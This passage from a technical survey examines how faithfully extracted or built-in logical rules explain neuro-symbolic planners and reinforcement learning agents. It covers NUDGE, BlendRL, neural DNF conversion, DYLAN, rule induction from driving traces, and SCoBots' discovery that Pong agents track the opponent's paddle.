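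### From knowledge graphs to planners

These proofs concern knowledge graphs, so applying them to planners is an inference. The merging argument is the easiest to apply because it does not depend on how the model computes its answer. If a planner acts differently with two similar objects than with one, plain rules may be unable to reproduce its behavior, as in the braking example.

NSRL adds up matches as Neural-LP does. This hardly matters in Blocks World, where each block rests on only one thing, so a chain of On atoms has at most one match between two objects. In traffic, a car can be near many vehicles, and the number of matches could change its decision.

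The soundness guarantee does not extend to NSRL because it requires the model to compare a sum of non-negative terms with a fixed threshold. In NSRL, the multilayer perceptron can make a high-confidence chain count against a move, and even when it doesn't, another move may have a higher value. Neither raising the extraction threshold nor replacing the sums with maximums would fix this. To get the guarantee, a designer would have to remove the perceptron and let the planner act whenever a score passes β.

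### The difficulty of checking a rule

To check a plain rule against a graph network that has non-negative weights and adds or averages its inputs, the checker writes the rule's body as a small dataset and runs the network on it. If the network adds its inputs, the checker must also try the cases in which several variables stand for the same object. For example, a braking rule might mention two vehicles, Z₁ and Z₂, but lack the condition Z₁ ≠ Z₂. When the variables stand for different vehicles, the score is 2 and the planner brakes, but when they stand for the same vehicle, the score is 1 and the planner does not brake, which is a counterexample to the rule. Checking one rule is quick, but the number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of predicates.

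Ordinary networks are much harder to check. Wurm considers rules of the form "if the input satisfies φ, the output satisfies ψ", where φ and ψ are combinations of linear inequalities. For networks of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, deciding whether such rules hold is co-NP-complete. A given counterexample is easy to confirm, but every known general method for showing that none exists can take exponential time.

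The proof turns a logical puzzle into a network whose output can reach 1 if and only if the puzzle has a solution. The rule "the output stays below 1" then holds exactly when there is no solution, so a fast method for checking rules would also solve these puzzles quickly, and nobody has found a fast way to solve them. The result also holds for networks that compute only with true and false. It describes the worst case, so a particular planner may be easier to check.

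Wurm also asks whether a set of rules is consistent, meaning that some network could satisfy all of them, and exhaustive, meaning that they determine the output for every input. The rule "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0" is consistent but not exhaustive, since both the zero function and a single ReLU unit satisfy it. Checking either property is co-NP-hard.

A finite set of such rules can be both consistent and exhaustive only if the network's output is constant. The rules limit the output to certain ranges and cannot relate it to the input by a formula, so wherever the output varies, one can change the function slightly within a small region without breaking any rule. No finite list of these rules could therefore determine varying waypoints like PlanT's exactly. The theorem does not cover a choice among a few discrete actions, for which exact rules may exist.

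### What graph-network planners can express

Logic can also describe what a planner's network is able to compute, even if nobody extracts a rule from it. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, trained graph networks to estimate how many steps remain before the goal. In each of 30 rounds, every atom of the state sends messages to the objects it contains, and every object updates its vector. The network then combines the vectors into a single estimate, and the planner chooses the action that leads to the state with the lowest estimate.

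Earlier theory relates graph networks to C2, first-order logic with two variables and counting. C2 can express counts such as "at least two vehicles are near the car", which are an obstacle for plain rules. A formula can also reuse its two variables. For example, "there is a block y on x, and a block x on y" describes a stack of three blocks without a third variable. This is enough to work out how many steps it takes to clear a block that has k others above it. With an empty gripper, it takes 2k − 1 steps, because the robot picks up all k blocks and has to put down all but the last.

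The networks were trained on small problems and tested on larger ones. The version that combines messages with a smooth maximum solved all 306 test problems, 300 of them in the fewest possible steps. The version that adds messages solved 270, including 242 in the fewest possible steps, and the theory does not explain this difference.

The six plans that were too long all came from Rovers, where several vehicles explore a planet and each has its own map. The condition "rover r can drive from x to y" involves three variables, and the optimal policy must combine such conditions into routes. To test this explanation, Ståhlberg and colleagues designed a simpler domain in which robot vacuum cleaners must clean a spot. When all the robots shared a map, the planner solved all 20 problems optimally. When each had its own map, it managed only one, or four if there were at most five robots, so the separate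 maps caused the difficulty rather than the number of robots.

Designers can sometimes avoid the limit by adding atoms to the state. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, added relations derived from existing ones, such as Above, the transitive closure of On. Their networks could then solve domains that need more than C2.

However, the 2021 design cannot compute every C2 feature. *Relational GNNs Cannot Learn C2 Features for Planning* (Chen, 2025) gives a counterexample with two objects, a and b, and one relation, q. The goal is q(a, b) and q(b, a). In one problem, the initial state contains q(a, a) and q(b, b), so the planner needs two steps. In the other, the goal is already true. The C2 formula "some goal atom is not yet true" distinguishes the two problems, but the network cannot, because a and b receive the same messages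 in both problems if they start with the same vector.

Chen tested this with 100,000 random sets of weights, and the network's outputs for the two problems never differed by as much as 1%. Even when the network was trained on only these two problems, whose correct values are 2 and 0, its average error never fell below 1, the lowest possible for a network that gives the same answer to both. The 2021 design fills half of each starting vector with random numbers, which could in principle let the network distinguish a from b, but Chen found no sign of this in tests of the public code.

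The 300 plans are still optimal, but the counterexample removes part of the theoretical explanation for them, because this network may be unable to learn a policy even if C2 can express it. Chen recommends representing objects as nodes and two-place relations as labelled edges, which brings the network closer to C2. *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025) establishes exact correspondences between graph networks with bounded aggregation and fragments of first-order logic, including C2.

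A formula that gives the right plan length may also differ from what the network computes. Ståhlberg and colleagues tested whether a linear function could recover the quantities in their handwritten formulas from the network's internal vectors. For the task of putting one block on another, the formula has separate terms for the number of blocks above each of the two. The total error over all the quantities was 0.96 on test data, but fell to 0.23 when they replaced the two numbers with their sum. The network had apparently learned the total number of blocks to remove, rather than the number in each column.

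## Planners that compute with weighted logical rules

Some planners compute each action from weighted logical rules, so nobody has to extract rules from a network or prove that they match it. Reading the rules may still not be enough to explain a choice, because the weights can matter as much as the wording and many of these planners leave part of the decision to a neural network.

Jiang and Luo's Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning (NLRL, 2019) was the first method to use trainable rules of this kind as a reinforcement learning policy. People write templates for the rules, NLRL generates every clause that fits, and training gives each clause a weight. The number of clauses grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations, which limited NLRL to small abstract worlds such as Blocks World. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*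 (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) introduced NUDGE, which keeps the weighted rules but uses a trained neural agent to find promising candidate rules.

### Forward chaining with degrees of truth

Differentiable forward chaining gives each atom a truth value between 0 and 1 and replaces "and" and "or" with arithmetic. NUDGE computes an action as follows:

1. Small functions of the objects' features give each state atom a truth value. Action atoms start at 0.
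2. For each candidate rule, NUDGE tries every way of assigning objects to the variables and multiplies the truth values of the body atoms.
3. It combines the products for different assignments with a soft "or", γ log Σ exp(xᵢ/γ), which is close to the largest product when γ is small.
4. It multiplies each rule's result by the rule's weight. The policy has a fixed number of slots, and in each slot a softmax divides a total weight of 1 among all the candidates. A soft "or" then combines the slots.
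5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, so that rules can use atoms that other rules have derived.
6. A softmax over the values of the action atoms gives the probability of each action.

An action can have several rules for different reasons, such as going right to fetch a key or to reach a door. NUDGE gives each reason its own action atom and combines these atoms using another soft "or" before the last step.

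Every step has a gradient, so training can adjust the weights. A separate neural network, the critic, estimates how much reward the agent will collect from each state. If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training increases the weights of the rules that supported it. After training, the agent chooses actions without the critic.

### One decision with two rules

Suppose the car at the junction has two rules, and that 0.8 and 0.6 are the largest weights they have in any slot:

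0.8: Brake ← Near(V), Crossing(V)

0.6: Go ← Ahead(V), Leaving(V)

To keep the example short, it includes only v1, which is driving away ahead, and v2, which is about to cross. The truth values are:

| | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Near** | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **Crossing** | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Ahead** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Leaving** | 0.8 | 0.1 |

For the braking rule, v1 gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and v2 gives 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The soft "or" of these is close to 0.63, so the value of Brake is 0.8 × 0.63 = 0.504. For the Go rule, v1 gives 0.72 and v2 gives 0.01, so the value of Go is 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.432. The softmax turns these values into probabilities of 0.52 for braking and 0.48 for going.

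The probabilities are close because the softmax receives numbers between 0 and 1. With two actions valued at 1 and 0, the largest possible gap, the better action still gets a probability of only 0.73. If the planner samples its action from these probabilities, the rules explain how likely each action was, but the choice between them is random.

Gradients show which atoms the value of Brake depends on. That value is 0.8 × Near(v2) × Crossing(v2), so its gradient is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for Near(v2) and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for Crossing(v2). The gradients for the atoms about v1, the vehicle ahead, are practically zero because the soft "or" gives almost no weight to the much smaller product, so only the crossing vehicle, v2, mattered for braking.

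However, a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose another vehicle is also crossing, with a product of 0.60. If γ is 0.01, v2 still receives about 95% of the gradient. Yet deleting v2 would lower the value of Brake only to 0.48, which is still higher than the value of Go.

The gradient of Brake also doesn't account for the value of Go. If v1 were pulling away more clearly, with Leaving(v1) at 0.95, the value of Go would rise to 0.513, making Go the more likely action. But the value of Brake and all its gradients would stay the same. Explaining why the planner braked instead of going requires the gradient of the difference between the two values.

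Delfosse and colleagues compute gradients of the action atoms for GetOut, a game in which the agent must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. In one state, the agent moves right, and two of the atoms with large gradients mean that it does not have the key and that the key is to its right. For a neural agent in the same state, the largest gradients are for the key's horizontal position (1.22) and horizontal velocity (1.21). The researchers judge the neural agent's explanation to be worse because the key's velocity is irrelevant to the task.

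That is a judgement about plausibility. The neural agent may really depend on the velocity, in which case the gradient has revealed a flaw in the agent. NUDGE has no predicate for velocity in this game, so its explanation could never include it.

### Where the candidate rules come from

NUDGE begins with a short rule for each action. It makes longer versions by adding one atom at a time to the body, keeps the best k versions and extends those in turn. To score a rule R, it runs R as if it were the whole policy and compares the result with the trained neural agent:

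score(R) = (1 / N(R)) × Σ over states s of π_neural(s) · π_R(s)

Here π_neural(s) and π_R(s) are the two lists of action probabilities, and their dot product is high when both assign high probability to the same action. N(R) measures how often the rule's body is true, and including it prevents very general rules from scoring high just because they usually apply.

After the search, NUDGE gives the candidate rules random weights and trains those weights to maximize reward. The finished policy may therefore behave differently from the neural agent, and its rules do not explain that agent.

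NUDGE's search produced small rule sets. When it kept only the best version of each rule, NUDGE used 5 rules in GetOut, 6 in 3Fishes (a game about eating smaller fish and dodging bigger ones) and 8 in Loot (a game about opening chests with keys). A version that accepted rules without guidance from the neural agent used 5, 30 and 40 rules respectively, and performed worse in all three games.

People still determine much of what the rules can express. For GetOut, Delfosse and colleagues supplied six predicates: an object's type, whether two objects are close, whether one is to the left or right of another, and whether the agent has or does not have the key. They also limited how often each predicate could appear in a rule. The initial rules specified object types, so the jumping rule included the agent and an enemy before the search began. The search then found that the agent should jump when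 the enemy is close. This rule correctly describes how NUDGE computes a jump, but it is weak evidence that NUDGE discovered the relevance of enemies on its own.

Such rules can mislead readers in two other ways, even though the planner runs them. A predicate may have the wrong grounding, as with the swapped pedestrians and red lights. The action names, which people added for readability, can also misdescribe what the rules do. If "left" means the same in 3Fishes as in the other games, the rule labelled "right to eat", with a weight of 0.779, applies when a smaller fish is to the agent's left, so the agent would move away from the fish. The rule labelled "up to eat" applies when the other fish is bigger than the agent.

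The weights also contain information that the wording of the rules does not. Delfosse and colleagues tested agents with the same rules but every weight set to 1. In Loot, these agents averaged a return of 0.51, about the same as random play (0.57), while NUDGE averaged 5.66. A reader who knew all the rules but not their weights would know little about how well the agent plays. In the published GetOut policy, the rule for going right to the key has a weight of only 0.291, so 71% of the weight in its slot belongs to other candidates, which also contribute to the result.

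Still, changing the rules can change the behaviour predictably. In a version of 3Fishes where colour determines which fish are safe to eat, the researchers replaced the predicate for size with one for colour, without retraining the agent. The edited agent had an average return of 3.26, compared with −0.37 for the neural agent, which could not be edited this way.

### BlendRL's mixture of rules and a neural network

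Rules are a poor fit for actions that need precise timing, such as punching a monkey or shooting at a shark. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, therefore combine a logical policy with a neural one:

π(s) = β π_neural(s) + (1 − β) π_logic(s)

The neural policy processes the pixels of an Atari screen, while the logical policy uses a list of objects. Another set of weighted rules determines β, the neural policy's share. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders to rescue a joey, these blending rules are:

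0.78: Neural ← a monkey is close to the player

0.51: Neural ← a coconut is close to the player

0.11: Logic ← nothing is around the player

Training adjusts both policies and the blending rules' weights together. It also rewards the agent for keeping β away from 0 and 1, so neither policy becomes inactive. The mixture in a trained agent therefore partly reflects this incentive, not only what the game requires.

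Shindo and colleagues plot β over 1,000 steps, or one to three games, and both policies take control at different times. They don't give an overall figure for how often the logic policy is in control. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, the agent relies mainly on its rules early in training. It shifts towards the neural policy as it progresses through the game and meets more enemies.

The combined agent scored much higher than either pure form:

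| Game | Neural policy only (PPO) | Rules only (NUDGE) | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 790 | 3,058 | 12,619 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 64 | 4,204 |
| Donkey Kong | 2,080 | 122 | 3,541 |

In Seaquest, agents trained with PPO, a standard method for training neural policies, concentrated on shooting sharks and never surfaced for oxygen. The NUDGE agents used the same action rules as BlendRL. The researchers had deliberately left out rules for punching, shooting and jumping over barrels to test whether BlendRL's neural policy could compensate. The missing rules probably explain much of NUDGE's low score in Seaquest, where even random play scores about 216. The comparison shows that a network can compensate for missing rules, but it does not measure how well an agent with a complete set of rules would play.

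A language model, GPT-4o, wrote BlendRL's rules and the functions that compute the predicates. The researchers present this as a way to avoid needing an expert, but their prompts already described the rules in English, so the model mainly translated those rules into logic. For example, one instruction was to go right to the ladder if the player is to the left of it and on the same level.

BlendRL explains an action by combining gradients from both policies in proportion to β. This can credit the wrong policy. Suppose β is 0.6, and the neural policy gives the submarine a 0.1 probability of surfacing while the rules give it 0.5. The neural policy contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the total probability, and the rules contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The rules therefore supply 77% of the probability of surfacing, but the explanation gives more weight to the neural policy's gradients.

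The opposite error is more serious. Shindo and colleagues found that when the neural policy is in control, the logical policy's explanation is still clear but may omit the object that matters, such as a monkey beside the player. The neural policy's importance map highlights relevant objects in these states, though it is noisy. The readable, logical explanation is therefore least reliable in dangerous moments, because that is when the blending rules give control to the neural policy.

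The blending rules are easier to trust because they compute β. In Seaquest, the rule that gives control to logic when oxygen is low has an unexpectedly small weight of 0.02, compared with 0.98 for the rule that gives control to the network when an enemy is close. The action rule for surfacing when oxygen is low may therefore have little influence when sharks are nearby.

### Turning soft weights into crisp rules

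In NUDGE and BlendRL, a person has to track soft truth values and weights. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) instead trains a soft model and then converts it into ordinary rules. The network has a layer of "and" nodes followed by a layer of "or" nodes, a structure called disjunctive normal form (DNF). It needs no templates or initial rules. Its inputs are fixed statements, such as "the agent is in cell 1", so the rules have no variables and are not first-order.

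Each input xᵢ ranges from −1 (false) to 1 (true), and an "and" node computes

y = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b), with b = max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|

For an "and" node with two weights of 6, b is −6. If both inputs are true, the sum is 12 − 6 = 6 and the node is true. If either is false, the sum is −6 or lower and the node is false. An "or" node uses the same formula with the sign of b reversed. When every weight is 6, −6 or 0 and every input is 1 or −1, a node is exactly equivalent to a rule, and a weight of −6 means "not".

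Trained weights usually have other values. The conversion removes connections that make little difference, then sets each remaining weight to 6 or −6, or to 0 if it is below a threshold. For policies that need to act at random, it converts only the "and" nodes and keeps the action probabilities from the "or" layer.

This conversion worked well in Door Corridor, a small grid where the agent has to open three doors. The network learned to finish the task in 26 of 32 training runs. The researchers converted 25 of these 26 networks into rules, and all 25 sets of rules finished the task in the fewest possible steps.

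In harder tasks, the rules performed worse than the network. For Blackjack, the win rate fell from 42.17% to 40.79%. The preferred action differed from a reference policy's in 27.92% of states, up from 20.66%, so the rules had changed the policy more than the win rate suggests. In Taxi, where the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a hotel, the converted models failed to finish from an average of 3.3 of the 300 starting positions.

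The one Door Corridor network that the researchers could not convert shows what goes wrong. In one state, its node for action 3 receives −0.51, 0.91 and −0.78 from three "and" nodes, with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. The value of b is 2.05, so the sum is

1.29 × (−0.51) + 0.76 × 0.91 + 4.33 × (−0.78) + 2.05 ≈ −1.3

The node is false, and the network chooses action 1. The conversion keeps the sign of each input but makes all the weights 6, which gives −6 + 6 − 6 + 12 = 6. The node is now true, so the rules select both action 1 and action 3. The only true input had the smallest weight, and the conversion gave it the same weight as the others.

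Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, propose a partial repair. Consider an "and" node with weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6, for which b is −12. The node is true if a1 and a5 are both false and at least two of three further conditions hold: a2 is false, a3 is false, a4 is true. The old conversion produces a single rule that requires all five conditions, and so misses three of the four input combinations that activate the node. The new method splits the node into three rules, one for each pair of further conditions:

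c ← not a1, not a5, not a2, not a3

c ← not a1, not a5, not a2, a4

c ← not a1, not a5, not a3, a4

Together, these match the original node on every true-or-false input. On nine of ten classification datasets, the new method lost less accuracy than the old one. In a mushroom identification task, for example, the old method lowered the F1 score by 0.316 and the new one lowered it by 0.029. The exception was a forest cover dataset, where the loss rose from 0.036 to 0.043.

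The researchers did not test the repair on policies, and it would not have fixed the Door Corridor network. The repair splits only "and" nodes, and each relevant "and" node in that network has a single input, so there is nothing to split. The error is in the "or" node. In the researchers' experiments, splitting "or" nodes worked worse than the old conversion because these nodes often receive intermediate values such as −0.51.

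Splitting time also grows exponentially with the number of inputs a node uses. The resulting rule sets were fairly short, averaging 4 to 48 rules across the datasets. Policies with random actions can need far more, because the conversion writes a separate rule for each combination of true and false "and" nodes that can occur. Ten nodes can produce up to 1,024 rules, each with its own list of action probabilities.

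### Composing skills with DYLAN

NUDGE and BlendRL choose one action at a time. *Learning from Less* (Ye, Arenz and Kersting, 2025) uses the same kind of differentiable forward chaining to build plans from larger skills, such as fetching a key or going through a door. Its planner, DYLAN, has an operator-like rule for each skill. GPT-4o drafted these rules and people corrected them.

DYLAN's trainable weights affect how it searches. Suppose it has to get from state A to state C, and the possible steps are A to B, B to A, and B to C. A planner that always follows the first available step in alphabetical order goes from A to B, back to A, and so on forever. A planner that explores all branches evenly avoids this loop but may waste time. DYLAN can adapt its search to the task because it learns planning-rule weights that make the goal's truth value high within a fixed number of reasoning steps.

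The researchers tested it in a grid world with coloured doors and compared it with PPO and another standard learning method, A2C. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Task | A2C | PPO | DYLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key | 59.2 | 63.8 | 100 |
| Reach the red door | 50.2 | 53.2 | 100 |
| Reach the goal | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Reach the goal without entering a trap | 41.2 | 42.0 | 98.2 |

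The A2C and PPO agents had trained only to reach the goal, so their low scores on the other tasks are unsurprising. The results show that DYLAN can combine existing skills for a new task without retraining, not that it learns individual skills better.

A DYLAN plan explains why the agent fetches the key before going to the door, because the planner derived that order from its rules. It does not explain the individual steps towards the key, which come from the policy for that skill. The rules also need a correct symbolic description of the state, which the game supplied in these experiments.

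Ye and colleagues also use DYLAN to give a neural agent extra reward during training for completing the steps of a plan in order. On a 16-by-16 grid, PPO failed to learn the task without this reward. The rules influence what the agent learns, but the trained network chooses the actions, so citing the plan as the reason for an action would need the same tests of faithfulness as any other explanation of a network.

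### Language-model rules and a neural trajectory

In driving, even a clear symbolic decision such as "yield" leaves open exactly how the car should move. Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning*, describe a planner that makes the decision with logic and draws the trajectory with a network:

1. A perception network turns camera images into facts about each object, including its type, distance, speed and estimated time to collision.
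2. The language model Qwen3 writes three to six rules for the current scene. Each suggests one of nine actions and one of six target speeds.
3. A logic solver combines these with fixed safety rules and selects one decision. Emergencies take priority over precautions, which take priority over traffic law and efficiency.
4. The planner converts the decision into a vector that influences the trajectory network and shifts the starting speed in a simple physical model of the car.
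5. The network predicts acceleration and steering, the physical model turns these into a trajectory, and the network adds a correction.

The solver's choice is easy to trace, but the rules that led to it are harder to survey because the language model writes new ones for every scene. There is no fixed policy to read, and at two scenes per second, ten minutes of driving would produce between 3,600 and 7,200 rules.

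The planner also has no step that requires the trajectory to follow the decision, although the decision influences the network. In a published example, the car is travelling at 6.9 m/s when a pedestrian crosses 4.5 m ahead. The solver selects a yield decision with a target speed of zero. The planner then lowers the starting speed in the physical model by about 2 m/s and initially brakes at about 2 m/s².

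If the braking stayed at that rate and the network added no correction, the modelled car would reach the pedestrian's position after 1.2 seconds, still moving at about 2.5 m/s, because it needs 6 m from its starting point to stop. The actual plan may brake harder later, and the pedestrian may have moved on by then, but the decision "yield, zero" alone does not show that the planned trajectory stops in time. The model also starts at 4.9 m/s, which is below the car's real speed.

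Wei and AbdAlmageed tested the planner on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, by comparing its trajectories with the human drivers'. Adding the logical decision to the network and physical model reduced the share of frames with a predicted collision from 0.11% to 0.075%. The average distance from the human trajectory fell only from 0.58 m to 0.57 m. The logic therefore seems to help in a small number of dangerous scenes. But the test is open-loop, meaning the plans never affect the recorded traffic, so it may underestimate collisions in real driving.

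In the pedestrian example, both the new planner and MomAD, the neural planner used for comparison, slowed the car down. The paper argues that the example shows why the new planner did so, whereas MomAD cannot give a reason. But the new planner's trajectory network processes the same kind of camera data as MomAD, so it might have braked without the solver's decision. One could test this by keeping the scene fixed, replacing "yield, zero" with "keep lane, normal" and measuring how the trajectory changes. The paper reports neither this test nor how often the trajectory follows the decision.

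## Rules induced from recorded behaviour

Researchers can also induce rules from a log of a planner's actions, without access to its weights. This works even for a neural network that contains no rules. But different sets of rules can fit the same log, and the planner may compute its actions in a way that resembles none of them.

### From a log to rules

The procedure is the same as in the unstacking example. People choose predicates to describe the recorded states. The planner's chosen actions become positive examples and the rejected ones become negative examples. A program then searches for the shortest rules that fit these examples.

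Calling these actions "rejected" overstates the evidence, because the log shows only that the planner did not take them. If two actions are equally good, the planner still takes only one, and the other becomes a negative example.

Suppose a car can either brake or keep going, and the log contains four situations. A vehicle counts as near if it is within 15 metres.

| | Vehicles | Atoms | Action |
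|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | One crossing, 8 m away | Crossing(a), Near(a) | Brake |
| **2** | One crossing, 12 m away, and one following, 30 m away | Crossing(a), Near(a), Behind(b) | Brake |
| **3** | One following, 25 m away | Behind(a) | Go |
| **4** | One oncoming, 40 m away | Oncoming(a) | Go |

If the car goes whenever no braking rule applies, two rules with a single condition fit all four situations:

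Brake ← Crossing(V)

Brake ← Near(V)

A thousand more situations would not distinguish the Near rule from the Crossing rule if the near vehicles in them were exactly the crossing vehicles. A fifth situation, with a single oncoming vehicle waiting 8 m away, does distinguish them, because the car should brake under the Near rule and go under the Crossing rule. If the planner goes, the Near rule is wrong.

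However, the rule "brake if a vehicle is both near and crossing" also fits all five situations. A search for the shortest rules would not return it, because the Crossing rule is shorter. Testing it requires a sixth situation, in which a vehicle crosses 50 m ahead. Preferring short rules keeps explanations readable, but is not evidence that the planner's computation is equally simple.

Anyone who can run the planner can create these situations instead of waiting for them to appear in the log.

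### Three rules for a driving agent

A doctoral paper by Veronese (2026), *Neuro-Symbolic Decision Making for Autonomous Agents*, summarizes an experiment in which rules learned from a driving agent's traces served as a planner and performed comparably to the agent. Veronese, Meli and colleagues (2023) give the details in *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*.

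The agent drove in a small simulated world with pedestrians and obstacles. Its reward combined three objectives in order of priority: pedestrian safety, passenger safety, and reaching the goal. The predicates gave the direction and distance of each pedestrian, obstacle and goal. The actions were slow and fast moves in a given direction.

Each recorded state produced two examples. One requires the rules to yield the agent's action, and the other forbids them from yielding the other type of action. In the published illustration, the agent moves down fast, so the second example forbids slow moves in every direction. Rules that also yielded a fast move to the left would still satisfy both examples.

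From 4,000 examples and about 300 candidate rules, the rule-learning program ILASP found three rules in about five seconds. Training the agent had taken about three hours. In the notation used here, with D for a direction and G and P for distances, the rules are:

MoveFast(D) ← Goal(D, G), G > 1, Pedestrian(D, P), P > 2

MoveSlow(D) ← Goal(D, G), G < 2, Pedestrian(D, P), P > 0

MoveSlow(D) ← Goal(D, G), G > 2, not Pedestrian(D, P), Distance(P)

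Veronese and colleagues conclude that the rules reflect that the agent learned to put pedestrians' safety before speed, but the details of two rules fit this reading less well. The MoveFast rule requires a pedestrian in the direction of the goal, so it never applies when the way is clear. The last rule, as printed, needs only one distance at which there is no pedestrian, although it appears to require a clear path. If the goal is four cells away and a pedestrian is one cell away in the same direction, P = 2 satisfies the condition, and the rule yields a slow move towards the pedestrian.

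The rules satisfied about 70% of the examples. Half of the examples only forbid actions, so an empty set of rules would satisfy 50%. The rules could reach 70% by also producing the agent's action in only 40% of the recorded states.

Veronese and colleagues then ran the rules as a planner in 1,000 random scenarios. They added a default action, equivalent to moving slowly, for states where no rule applied.

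| Average per run | Trained agent | Rule planner |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 5.325 | 4.175 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 0.077 | 0.07 |
| Collisions with obstacles | 0.0 | 0.33 |

The paper describes the rule planner's performance as slightly better than the agent's, since it took fewer steps and, excluding the default action, hit fewer pedestrians. But the rule planner hit an obstacle about once every three runs, while the agent never did. The default action apparently accounts for 79% of these obstacle collisions, and the learned rules for the rest.

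### What a similar score shows

The collisions show that the explanation is incomplete. None of the three rules mentions obstacles, although the vocabulary includes them. The agent avoided every obstacle, so its policy must take them into account in some way, but the rules omit obstacle avoidance, the second of its three priorities. This omission may also explain the rule planner's shorter routes, if the agent was taking detours around obstacles.

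If the rules and the agent had scored the same on every measure, the rules would have been a usable substitute for the agent, and someone might well prefer them because an engineer can read and edit three rules. Equal scores would still not have shown that the two choose the same actions or act for the same reasons. A score adds up the consequences of many actions, and different actions can have the same consequences. For example, two cars can reach the same goal without a collision by different routes. Even on the same route, one may slow down for a pedestrian and the other for a parked car beside the pedestrian.

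In Veronese's later work, the rules have a more direct role. One method learns rules from batches of an agent's experience during training and uses them to influence which actions the agent explores. Another takes rules from simple tasks and uses them to guide a deep reinforcement learning agent in harder ones. In both cases, the rules and the values the agent learns from rewards together help cause its behaviour during training.

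### Decision trees over object relations

Distillation trains a simpler model to imitate a more complex one. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) use it to build Atari-playing agents called SCoBots. A SCoBot first lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. Fixed functions then compute relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or an object's speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and an algorithm called VIPER distils the network into a decision tree.

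VIPER runs the current decision tree, records the action the neural network would take in each state the tree reaches, and fits a new tree to all the actions recorded so far. The training data therefore includes states that result from the tree's mistakes, which would be missing from a log of the network's actions alone.

Each path through the tree is a rule. In one state of a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right because its horizontal distance from the left flag is greater than 15 pixels. These rules name particular objects instead of using variables, so they are less general than first-order rules.

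The choice of relations matters more for a tree than for a network, because each test in the tree compares a single number with a threshold. If the tree is given the vertical distance between two paddles, it can determine which is higher with one test. If it is given only the two heights, each with 100 possible values, it needs at least 198 tests, because every height of one paddle requires its own threshold for the other. Removing the relations worsened the trees' scores in six of nine games but significantly affected the neural version in only one, probably because a network can recompute relations from positions.

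SCoBots with relations performed at least as well as convolutional networks in all nine games. The SCoBots received nearly perfect object lists from the game's memory, so the comparison excludes most errors in detecting objects.

When a SCoBot plays with its tree, the tree's rules determine its actions. Whether the tree also explains the original network depends on how closely the two agree. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) compared the scores of SCoBot networks with those of rules extracted from them by ECLAIRE, a method that turns a network into if-then rules that vote on the action. The table gives average scores with correct object lists. Random play scores −20.7 in Pong and 0.1 in Boxing.

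| Inputs and hidden layers | Pong, network | Pong, rules | Boxing, network | Boxing, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All relations, two layers | 17.4 | 4.8 | 93.0 | 91.2 |
| All relations, one layer | 17.0 | −15.8 | 97.0 | 77.4 |
| Selected relations, two layers | 19.0 | 15.0 | 78.8 | 67.2 |
| Selected relations, one layer | 14.6 | 10.6 | 47.4 | 46.0 |

A large drop in score is more informative than a similar score. In the Pong configuration where the score fell from 17.0 to −15.8, the rules must differ from the network in states that affect the score. In the Boxing configuration where it fell from 93.0 to 91.2, they may agree almost everywhere or choose different punches that work equally well. Grandien and colleagues also found the rules hard to interpret because there were many of them, their conditions were long, and several rules with conflicting actions could apply to the same state.

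### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, a player moves a paddle up or down to meet the ball. Delfosse and colleagues examined the tree of a SCoBot that played well and found that the agent largely ignored the ball and chose its moves based on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's.

They then looked at how the opponent moves. Its paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, so the correlation between the two heights is above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide. A log of ordinary play therefore contains little evidence to distinguish "follow the ball" from "follow the opponent", just as the four driving situations could not distinguish Crossing from Near.

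To test the finding, Delfosse and colleagues used two altered versions of the game. In NoEnemy, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. The scores of both the SCoBots and convolutional agents that had learned from the screen fell to the level of random play. In LazyEnemy, the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), the software does this by repeatedly overwriting the opponent's position with its previous value while the ball is travelling towards the agent. Agents also played worse in this version.

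LazyEnemy is a cleaner test than hiding the paddle. Agents never saw a screen without the paddle in training, so they might fail just because the input is unfamiliar. LazyEnemy keeps every object in view but breaks the correlation that the agents relied on.

This is the strongest case so far of a readout leading to a tested discovery. The tree suggested that the agents used a specific and surprising strategy, the game's behaviour explained why it would work, and the altered games confirmed that the agents depended on it. For the convolutional agents, the evidence came from the altered games, and the tree was only a clue because it came from a different agent. The convolutional agents' importance maps did not show which object the agent was following. They highlighted both paddles and the ball, which would probably have reassured a viewer, since all three matter in Pong.

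SCoBots without the opponent in their object list could play both the original game and NoEnemy. The symbols were useful for finding this shortcut, but reducing it may not require a full symbolic description of the scene. According to Blüml and colleagues, OCCAM's masks can also mitigate it without one.

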